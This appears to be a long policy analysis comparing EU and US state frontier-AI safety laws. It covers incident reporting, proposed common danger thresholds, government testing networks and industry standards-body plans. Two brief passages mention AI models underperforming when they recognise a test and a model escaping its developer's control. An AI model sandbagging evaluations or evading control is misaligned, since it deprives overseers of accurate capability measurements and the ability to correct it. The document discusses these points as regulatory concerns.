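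Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company can't tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must explain any material deviation from the law's requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this audit requirement with laws that rely on companies' own accounts of their compliance. But the audit covers compliance with the law, and the law lets the company choose its thresholds. A company with a lax threshold can pass, just as a firewall with modest security claims can earn a high assurance level.

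Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The laws are largely similar in their definitions and the contents of frameworks, but differ more in their agencies, deadlines and audits.

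The laws could also diverge, because New York and Illinois copied California's wording without agreeing to update it together. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year from January 2027. New York's office starts recommending changes to its law in 2028, and the Illinois agency in 2029. If California raises its computing threshold, the other two states' thresholds will stay at 10²⁶ until their own legislatures act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill a senator introduced in May 2026, would require minimum standards for companies' frameworks, which California does not.

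### A stolen model under all four regimes

Suppose a large American developer discovers at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied its newest model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the company's safeguards, though nobody has been hurt so far. The model is above all the computing thresholds. The company offers it in the EU and all three states, and has signed the Code's safety chapter.

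The Code requires a first report to the AI Office within five days of a serious security breach, which includes the theft of weights. The three states require a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If thieves used a stolen model to steal $900 million without injuring anyone, none of the three would require a report, because the damage would be below $1 billion.

Two weeks later, at noon on 15 March, the company learns that criminals have used the stolen model to attack a hospital in France, and that a patient has died. The state laws don't require the death to happen in the state, so the theft has probably become reportable in all three.

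| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline for the theft alone | Deadline after the death | What the first report contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 6 March | 25 March | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, company's response |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | None | 30 March | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
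| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None | Noon on 18 March | Same as California |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | None | Noon on 18 March | Same as California |

If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the Code's deadline would be two days instead of ten. If the criminals are threatening more hospitals, the state laws also require the company to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. After the first report, the Code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the end of the incident.

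The states' reporting periods may also start at different times. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred. California's period starts with "discovering" the incident, a word the law does not define. If investigators need another week to confirm that the criminals used the stolen model, the company could argue that its California deadline is 6 April.

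When New York amended its RAISE Act, it gave up a way to cover the theft before anyone was hurt. The original act counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident, according to the National Law Review, so it would probably have required a report in early March. The amended act uses California's narrower wording, which shows how a shared text can spread faults as well as benefits.

The narrow wording spares officials many reports about attempted break-ins, and other laws may require the company to disclose some thefts. But a government that learns of stolen weights only after a death can't warn hospitals before anyone dies. Elsewhere in SB 53, California's legislators used a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers a theft that damages property. That definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, but it doesn't require the company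 to report anything.

### Duties that repeat and duties that conflict

In the hospital case, the company owes reports to at least five offices. The three state reports contain the same four items, so the company can write one report within 72 hours and send it to all three states. This is sooner than California requires, but no rule forbids reporting early.

The incident rules and framework requirements in these four regimes contain no clear case where obeying one rule means breaking another. A company can meet the shortest deadline, write the most detailed framework and hire the auditor Illinois requires without breaking a rule elsewhere. California's lawmakers did foresee conflicts with the federal government, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

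Fritz and Giardini, who compared 11 AI rulebooks from around the world, argue that companies spend considerable resources on separate notices after an incident when they should be limiting the harm. They found that governments that share broad principles prioritize them differently, choose different rules to carry them out and vary the details of those rules. The three states differ mostly in the details, so a company's lawyers can decide once whether an incident meets the states' shared definition, but they need a separate analysis for the EU. The argument therefore applies more strongly to the differences between the EU and the states than to those among the states.

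### Signing only part of the EU Code

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is only for models with systemic risk, and companies can sign the chapters separately. The Commission's August 2025 list of companies that had signed the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Companies can join later, so this list shows only the initial split.

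The Act binds all these companies whether or not they sign, but a company that rejects a chapter has to show compliance in some other way. A company can accept or reject each of the three chapters, which allows eight positions, including signing nothing.

Given the positions the companies took in 2025, Anthropic and xAI would have to report the stolen model within five days. Meta would only have to follow the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so Meta could argue that a theft alone doesn't qualify.

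When a company signs only part of the Code, the AI Office at least knows which part it hasn't accepted. The office can ask xAI, which hasn't accepted the copyright chapter, how it complies instead. This option may also have brought xAI under safety commitments it would otherwise have refused. Differences among full signatories are harder to see, because the Code lets each company define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, and the public may get only a summary.

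### How officials apply the same words

California's SB 53 leaves companies similar freedom. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for their disclosures. Companies must explain how they incorporate national and international standards, but the law does not name any they must follow.

The law does, however, give companies' own promises legal force. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would make it harder to weaken a commitment without explanation, as Stelling and colleagues found some companies had done.

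Much will depend on how strictly officials read the frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, examines the choices California faces in applying SB 53, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports. The report calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, a concern that the theft example supports. Several of its authors have since changed jobs, including one who moved to the state office that receives the incident reports and another who moved to Anthropic.

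Agencies could create variants by interpreting the shared text differently. If New York's office insisted on measurable thresholds and California accepted words like "severe", companies could write one strict framework or add a supplement for New York. A single framework would be easier to compare across companies. But a company must follow whatever it publishes, so it might prefer to make stricter promises only where officials require them.

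### Should one federal rule replace the state laws?

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, according to IAPP, the White House issued an executive order to try to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Such an order puts pressure on states but doesn't repeal their laws. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions California had faced, and hoped that the state's experience would inform federal policy.

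Supporters of a single rule can point out that companies release frontier models nationwide. If a company follows the strictest state's law everywhere, legislators in Illinois effectively set the rules for people in Texas, who never voted for them. The federal government also has classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no state agency can match. Companies can manage three similar laws, but 50 could require 50 disclosure statements and several incompatible audits.

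Opponents answer that a weak federal rule could be worse than the patchwork. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement of California's law would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Eight months later, Illinois addressed part of this problem by requiring audits, which it couldn't have done if Congress had made SB 53 the only permitted rule in 2025.

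This objection applies to a federal ceiling, which stops states from going further, but not to a federal floor. With only a floor, companies would still face different rules in different states. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether uniformity is worth more than the improvements states might make, and that depends on how strict the federal rule is.

The states have already prepared for a federal rule to replace part of their laws. Each law lets officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a company that follows the federal rule then meets the state's reporting duty. But the conditions differ. If Congress required reports within 72 hours but no audits, California and New York could both accept the rule, though under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) companies would still have to send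 New York's office a copy of each report. Illinois couldn't accept it, because the state requires a federal rule to include equivalent audits. If Congress chose California's 15-day deadline instead, New York would probably have to reject the rule too.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would lapse once federal requirements overlapped with it. That would remove the duplication, but the federal requirements could be less strict than the state's.

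The case for one federal rule is strongest for incident reports. Sending the same four items to three states does not improve safety, and a single office could more easily notice that the same intruder had stolen models from two companies. The case is weaker for audits. Illinois was the first state to require them, and its first audits are not due until 2028, so a ban on state audits before then would prevent anyone from learning whether they work.

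## Proposals for common AI thresholds, tests and a standards body

No frontier AI law in Europe or the United States sets a maximum level of danger for a model. In 2026, researchers and companies made several proposals to fill this gap. Some would apply the same threshold and test to every company. Others cover who would run the tests and what would happen to a company whose model failed.

The most detailed proposal for a common threshold is the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues. They want a common minimum threshold and a single measurement procedure that outsiders can use to check whether a model has reached it. They tried this approach for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

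### Turning a threshold into expected harm

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure danger by expected harm per year:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

They calculate this for each type of attack, with and without the AI model, and add up the differences. They then multiply the extra harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, lower if the company vets its customers, and higher if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards.

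The following example uses invented numbers for two groups of attackers.

| Attackers | Attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, no AI | 1,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Amateurs, with the model | 1,400 | 10% | $100,000 | $14 million |
| Professionals, no AI | 100 | 20% | $2 million | $40 million |
| Professionals, with the model | 110 | 30% | $2 million | $66 million |

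With public access, the model adds $9 million of harm from amateurs and $26 million from professionals, for a total of $35 million. If the company accepts only vetted customers, the factor for amateurs might fall to 0.01, but the factor for professionals falls only to 0.1 because they can pose as a legitimate business. The extra harm is then 0.01 × 9 + 0.1 × 26 = $2.69 million, nearly all of it from professionals. If the company lets anyone download the model and the factor is 2, the extra harm is $70 million. Under a common limit of $10 million, the company could offer this model only to vetted customers.

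The method makes OpenAI's skill-based cyber threshold comparable with Google DeepMind's harm-based one, but someone has to supply every number in the table.

### The cyber floor and the numbers behind it

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and assume how much each would grow if attackers had Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The results are in billions of dollars a year.

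| Who can use the model | Extra harm | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 135.8 | 27.2–271.6 |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 67.9 | 13.6–135.8 |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 39.3 | 7.9–78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.32 | 0.06–0.63 |
| Company staff | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because California's figure is for a single incident and theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds.

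They also acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own illustrative values. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the release factors. If vetting worked a little over three times worse than they assume, the central estimate for vetted customers would pass $1 billion.

They are more confident that the harm from public access to such a model exceeds $1 billion, because this holds across the whole range. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any assumption that AI increases cybercrime leads to the same conclusion, which therefore provides little information about a particular model.

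The total could be too low because it includes only the extra attacks that AI makes possible and assumes that existing attackers don't become more successful. If existing attackers' success rates for the six less sophisticated types of attack rose to match those of the new attacks, the total would be about $164 billion. The total could also be too high because it leaves out any help AI gives to defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel out all the extra phishing, fraud and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

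Anterola and colleagues also have two conflicting figures for one important input, the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company's network succeeds. They use 60%, from a test of Mythos Preview, but multiplying their estimates for the separate stages of such an attack gives 8.4%. They report this sevenfold gap as an open question.

The proposed floor uses a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches the lowest level of the floor if it sometimes completes all 32 steps using at most 100 million tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. None of the listed models from before 2026 did this. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

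OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered nothing in its policy. The common floor would have applied to both models. But a company without a threshold can still take precautions, and Anthropic limits access to advanced cyber skills through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

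The floor's statistical rule needs revising. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with their chosen method, Clopper–Pearson, a single success is always enough. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time has an 18% chance of reaching the floor in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. They want the number of attempts set in advance, but whoever sets it partly decides how strict the floor is.

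The lowest level also no longer tells leading models apart, since two of them passed it in spring 2026. The paper proposes higher levels for models that find and exploit unknown flaws or break into well-defended targets. It suggests tests for these levels but doesn't set pass marks.

### Why there is no biological floor yet

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological weapons attack into six stages and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. Researchers can compare estimates for cyberattacks with records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare with. A suitable test would have to cover every stage, give results that other laboratories had confirmed, and be hard enough for the newest models. Anterola and colleagues found no test that meets all three requirements.

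In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and were reported without margins of error, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may not be meaningful. A model may also perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

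Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future floor. It would apply if a model multiplied the chance of a successful attack by an agreed factor, such as 2, and if the gain came from the practical stages that now stop most attackers. They argue that more help with planning would not change the overall chance of success.

That argument is too strong, because doubling any one factor in a product doubles the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planning succeeds 40% of the time and all the later stages together 1% of the time, so the overall chance is 0.4%. If AI raises the planning figure to 80%, the overall chance doubles to 0.8%, though the difficult later stages still keep it low. Leaving planning out of the floor makes sense only if models can hardly help with it any further. Models score near the maximum on written planning tests, but that doesn't prove that a real attacker's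 plans would nearly always work.

I think the paper is stronger for choosing not to name a figure, since a number based on guesses could easily become a legal standard before anyone checked it.

### A break in the rate of AI progress

Anterola and colleagues set their threshold for automated AI research at progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months, without estimating harm.

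The proposed threshold combines two companies' rules. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate, which over a year adds one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, the extra progress is (5 − 1) × 3/12, also one year. The proposal uses OpenAI's version because only a more capable model would meet it, so every company should be able to accept it as a minimum.

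To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, its best model went from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days up to Mythos Preview:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of the threshold of five times. They estimated the earlier trend from only two models, using somewhat imprecise scores taken from a published document. But that trend would have to be about half as steep for Mythos Preview to cross the threshold, so their conclusion that it did not is probably right.

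A bigger problem is that the threshold is lenient. A company could progress at 2.7 times the trend for a year, gaining 1.7 extra years of progress, without ever reaching it. The common floor would probably not have applied when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, because Anthropic's last published estimate was below a factor of 2.

The threshold also measures past progress, since a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research. It uses release dates when completion dates aren't public. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview three months later with the same score, the measured rate would have fallen from 2.7 to about 1.6 times the trend. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits to address such delays.

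### What governments found when they tested together

A common threshold is useful only if different testers get the same result for the same model. Government AI institutes have been working on this since November 2024, when they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has run three joint exercises.

In the first round of tests, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led an assessment of Meta's Llama 3.1, covering its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its use of several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results.

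Singapore led the second exercise, with participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They tested two openly available models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards, and used both people and an AI model to grade the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader didn't always agree with the human graders. Whether a model passes a safety test could therefore depend on the language of the test and who or what grades it.

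The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests, because the methods were still too new for the scores to mean much.

Anterola and colleagues report that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved models' performance on a simulated company network by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A laboratory that tests with a small token budget could therefore judge a model safe when another laboratory would judge it dangerous.

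In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name fits its work, which is mainly on how to measure AI systems. The network doesn't set thresholds, and unlike Common Criteria members, its members don't have to accept each other's results.

### Who would apply a common threshold?

Even a good minimum standard needs enforcement. Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body can compel audits against a standard shared by all companies and punish those that fail to meet it.

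In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. In the design TechCentral describes, AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

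The timing probably helped Hassabis's case. In June the US government had placed export controls on two new Anthropic models after researchers got around a safeguard. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A body with published tests would make such decisions more predictable, though the government would keep its export powers.

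Google's own policy paper is milder than Hassabis's plan. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the positions of four other companies. Under Google's plan, developers would self-certify a much more capable model to an industry-funded body before releasing it, and the government would have no discretion to block the release. Auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process, which would leave the differences between companies' thresholds in place.

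Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to stop unsafe models. In November the company's draft bill for Congress set narrow conditions for using that power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

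| | Hassabis's body | Google's policy paper | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Industry-funded body under US oversight | Industry-funded body under US oversight | Department of Commerce |
| Who checks the model | The body | The developer, with yearly audits | The developer and registered outside evaluators |
| Who can block it | The body, once passing is compulsory | Nobody at their own discretion | A federal judge |

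Anthropic's bill has the clearest legal power but would be hard to use against a biological danger. The government would have to convince a judge that the risk was large and imminent, and Anterola and colleagues found that the evidence for such an estimate doesn't exist. Hassabis's standards body would only have to show that a model had failed a test, which is easier to prove but leaves the difficult judgement to whoever writes the test.

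OpenAI wants the government to build up its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the main testing body, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's proposal doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release. It would instead give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training, and argues that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead.

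### Does the companies' standards body exist?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a joint standards body in July 2026, according to etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the leading companies would have to create one even without the government's support.

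The three companies may have had little choice. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from unnamed sources in a report by The Information, which 李 summarised in September in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

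The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The companies hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Membership was also undecided, though they didn't expect Meta and many developers of downloadable models to be in the first round of assessments.

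As far as public evidence shows, the authority was still a plan at the start of December 2026. The companies aimed to launch it at the end of the year or in early 2027. A news aggregator reported a launch in October, but neither the companies nor any major news outlet has confirmed this.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

The Frontier Model Forum is one of two existing arrangements that are weaker than the planned authority. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023 to work on safety and standards for frontier AI. In July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. The Forum publishes guidance on subjects such as thresholds, but its members still set their own thresholds. The planned authority is supposed to have more power to put standards into practice. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that this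 would help, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry.

The other arrangement is a one-page accord that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities, set up an internal verification team, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the accord sets no deadlines or penalties and names no auditors, and that the companies already had most of these structures. An auditor could at least find that a company had ignored its own rules, but without a common threshold, two auditors could approve very different levels of danger.

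The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed a stronger body, and it asks for much less than that body would have. The Seoul commitments won broad support in a similar way. The Paris declaration of November 2026 is another attempt at a common standard, but it adds a further variant with different signatories. It commits them to some independent testing and to shutting systems down in an emergency, though BetaKit noted that nobody had yet explained how to enforce these commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed both the accord and the declaration, while Google and Meta have signed only the accord.

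### Could the largest companies use safety rules against rivals?

Critics worry that the companies being regulated would control the regulator, a problem known as regulatory capture. AI Central argues that if Congress turns the accord into law, the signatories will have written rules they already meet, while smaller rivals will have to pay for new staff and audits. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

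Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the companies' fears are genuine but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". It also cites a Mozilla estimate that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they would benefit from rules that made downloadable ones harder to release.

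Supporters can answer that the proposals spare small developers. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's plan applies to developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These limits deal well with the cost to a small start-up, but they do less for a large developer of downloadable models, which could fail the test because of how it treats open release. The calculation by Anterola and colleagues doubles a model's expected harm if people can download it, compared with public access. That factor of 2 is a guess, and a board dominated by companies with closed models shouldn't choose it.

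Antitrust law could be a separate obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors. A shared test would be easier to defend than an agreement to delay products, because each company could still decide when to release a model. Government supervision, open membership and published reasons for decisions would also make the body easier to defend. The power to delay a dangerous model would make it more useful for safety, but would also make it look more like a cartel. A law that gave the final decision to a public authority would largely avoid this problem. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies, but according to AI Central it is looking at how they disclose and contain incidents, not at the planned standards body.

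Others think a voluntary body would be too weak to matter. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, as saying that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He says the Basel Committee worked because breaking its rules carried real penalties. Basel III only partly supports him, because the Committee can't fine its members and both the EU and the United States have departed from the Basel III text. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can find a fault, but someone also has to make the company fix it.

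### Chinese developers and downloadable models

Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model from any country, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to take part. Requiring models to pass before they could be sold in the United States would affect Chinese companies that wanted American customers, but it would do little about a model that people can download from anywhere, because nobody can recall the copies. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure, and his company released its latest model openly.

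There are some signs that cooperation is possible, though none of them commits a Chinese company to a common threshold. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has called for American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI. Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China to slow down AI systems that improve themselves, modelled on the nuclear arms talks between Washington and Moscow.

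Chinese participation would also make the tests harder to keep secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, and tests on weapons may contain dangerous information, so governments will be reluctant to share them with a rival. Governments could start with less sensitive subjects, as the network of AI institutes did, or agree on how to report incidents.

A threshold that binds only American companies could still be worth having. If Mozilla's estimate is right and a closed American model is about four months ahead of similar models that anyone can download, restricting the American model would give defenders up to four months to fix the flaws it can find. That would help makers of software that can be updated quickly, but it is much too short for a hospital or power company that replaces its equipment every ten years.

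## Why the cases split, and when variation was justified

Designers of a common AI threshold or test need to know why parties so often leave a shared standard. The table compares eight cases, including the tanker fleet, which kept a single version of its standard.

| Case | What the parties shared | Who could approve a change | Who bears the cost of a change | Measure of commonality | What stayed common |
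|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | One basic aircraft | The services, by consensus in a joint office | All three services | Share of airframe weight | Cockpit, displays and handling |
| NH90 | Two basic helicopters | Each customer, with the manufacturer | That customer at first, later the others too | Number of variants | Many spare parts |
| Tanker fleet | One aircraft type | All members together | All members | Number of configurations | The whole aircraft |
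| Common Criteria | Security tests and certificates | Members jointly for recognition, each government for its own purchases | Manufacturers that repeat tests | Assurance level accepted abroad | Certificates based on joint profiles, and others up to EAL 2 |
| Basel III | Minimum capital rules | Each member's lawmakers and regulators | Competing banks and, in a crisis, the public | Grades for parts of the rules | Most parts of the text |
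| AI safety frameworks | A promise to set thresholds | Each company | Outsiders who compare them, and the public if a threshold is weak | Number of policies covering a subject | The format |
| AI management standards | ISO/IEC 42001 | National and European standards bodies | Companies that sell in several markets | Tables of matching clauses | All of it in India and Australia, some clauses in Europe |
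| State AI laws | California's wording | Each legislature | Companies that report to several offices | Comparison of the texts | Most definitions |

The measures differ from row to row, so the table can't show which group kept the most in common. Eight cases can show that an explanation sometimes fails, but they are too few to estimate how much each cause contributes.

### Five explanations

Different needs explain the split between fighter designs best, since the Navy can't use an aircraft too weak to land on its ships. But parties also split when their needs are much the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their cyber thresholds differently, although they worry about the same criminals.

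In the NH90 programme, private gains and shared costs mattered more, because each customer kept the saving from its own variant while others paid part of the later cost. The audits that Illinois requires don't fit this explanation, because if they make frontier models safer, most of the people who benefit will live outside Illinois.

Vague wording made it easy for AI companies to sign the Seoul commitments and then choose very different thresholds. The Basel text was precise enough for reviewers to identify a departure and calculate how it would change a bank's capital ratio, but that didn't stop the EU from keeping its discount for loans to small businesses.

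Parties also diverge when their schedules differ. When the United States was late with its Basel III rules, Britain and the EU postponed parts of theirs. But a common schedule isn't enough to keep designs alike. The three versions of the F-35 were developed in one programme from the start, and their airframes still became less alike.

The NH90 helicopter ended up with 23 variants partly because no authority could refuse new ones. But designs can split even when an authority tells the parties to share one. Congress told the Navy to share a fighter design with the Air Force, and the Navy still developed the F/A-18.

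These explanations work better together. Different needs and private gains give a party a motive to leave the common version, while vague text, separate schedules and the lack of an authority give it the opportunity. The tanker fleet's members had little motive and no opportunity, so we can't tell from their success which mattered more. Congress failed to hold the Navy to a common fighter, which suggests that a strong enough motive can overcome even a powerful authority. AI companies have no physical reason to use different thresholds, so an authority might have more success with them than Congress had with the Navy.

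### How industrial product families drift apart

Manufacturers often build several products from shared parts, known as a platform. Their experience helps test how much authority matters, because a single company's managers can usually refuse a variant. Boas studied seven families of such products in *Commonality in complex product families*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They were cars, military aircraft, commercial aircraft, business aircraft, communications satellites, printing presses and machines for making computer chips. Sharing within the families was highest during planning and then declined significantly.

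Boas, Cameron and Crawley (2013) call this decline "divergence" in *Divergence and lifecycle offsets in product families with commonality*. By 2010 the research group had also studied three government projects, and commonality had fallen in all ten of its cases, even under a common boss (Cameron, Rhodes and colleagues, 2010, *Divergence in Platform Commonality*).

Products in a family may diverge partly because companies usually develop them one after another, so the team working on the first product makes many of the decisions before anyone can represent the later ones. Boas and colleagues predict that these gaps between products make divergence worse, but their study was exploratory and didn't establish how much.

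Cameron and colleagues describe a car maker that designed a common platform for an SUV and a truck, which it expected to cut the staff needed over the project's lifetime by 20%. The company developed the platform alongside the SUV and started on the truck two years later, although it expected to build twice as many trucks. The SUV was heavier, so the platform got more powerful brakes. The truck team then found that a modified version of its old brakes would be lighter and cheaper, and dropped the common ones.

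Whether that was a good decision depends on costs the truck team may not have considered. In a made-up example, the common brakes cost $300 per vehicle and the truck team's own brakes cost $280. When the trucks stop using the common brakes, the company makes far fewer of them, and their cost rises to $350 per vehicle. For every two trucks and one SUV, the company saves $40 on the trucks but spends $50 more on the SUV. If the cost rises only to $330, the company spends $30 more on the SUV and saves $10 overall.

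The researchers would call the $330 case beneficial divergence, because the change improves the programme as a whole. The $350 case is detrimental, because it helps one product without an overall benefit. They accept divergence when the market or technology changes, or when design work shows the products are less similar than planners assumed. They don't accept it when it results from poor management, a failure to consider the products' lifetime costs, or a wish to be different. *Costing Commonality* (Cameron, 2011) cites earlier research on Honda, which wanted to carry over 50% of the parts for its 1993 Accord, up from 12%. One of the first obstacles was its engineers' pride in finding a unique solution for every model.

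Another cause is obsolescence, which *Divergence the impact of lifecycle changes on commonality* lists along with new technology and changed requirements. AI tests also become obsolete, and if companies replace them at different times, their results stop being comparable even if nobody wanted a variant.

The evidence on cost is weaker than the evidence that commonality declines. Only one of the seven industrial organisations, the F-35 programme, had a consistent measure of commonality. Between 2002 and 2005, the common share of one version's airframe fell from 40% to 19%, while the development budget grew by $10.4 billion. Cameron and colleagues don't claim that the fall caused the increase, and they warn against comparing falls across programmes, because one team may set its commonality goal after two years of work and another at its first meeting. The 19% is also lower than any of RAND's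 figures for 2008, so the two sources probably counted common parts differently.

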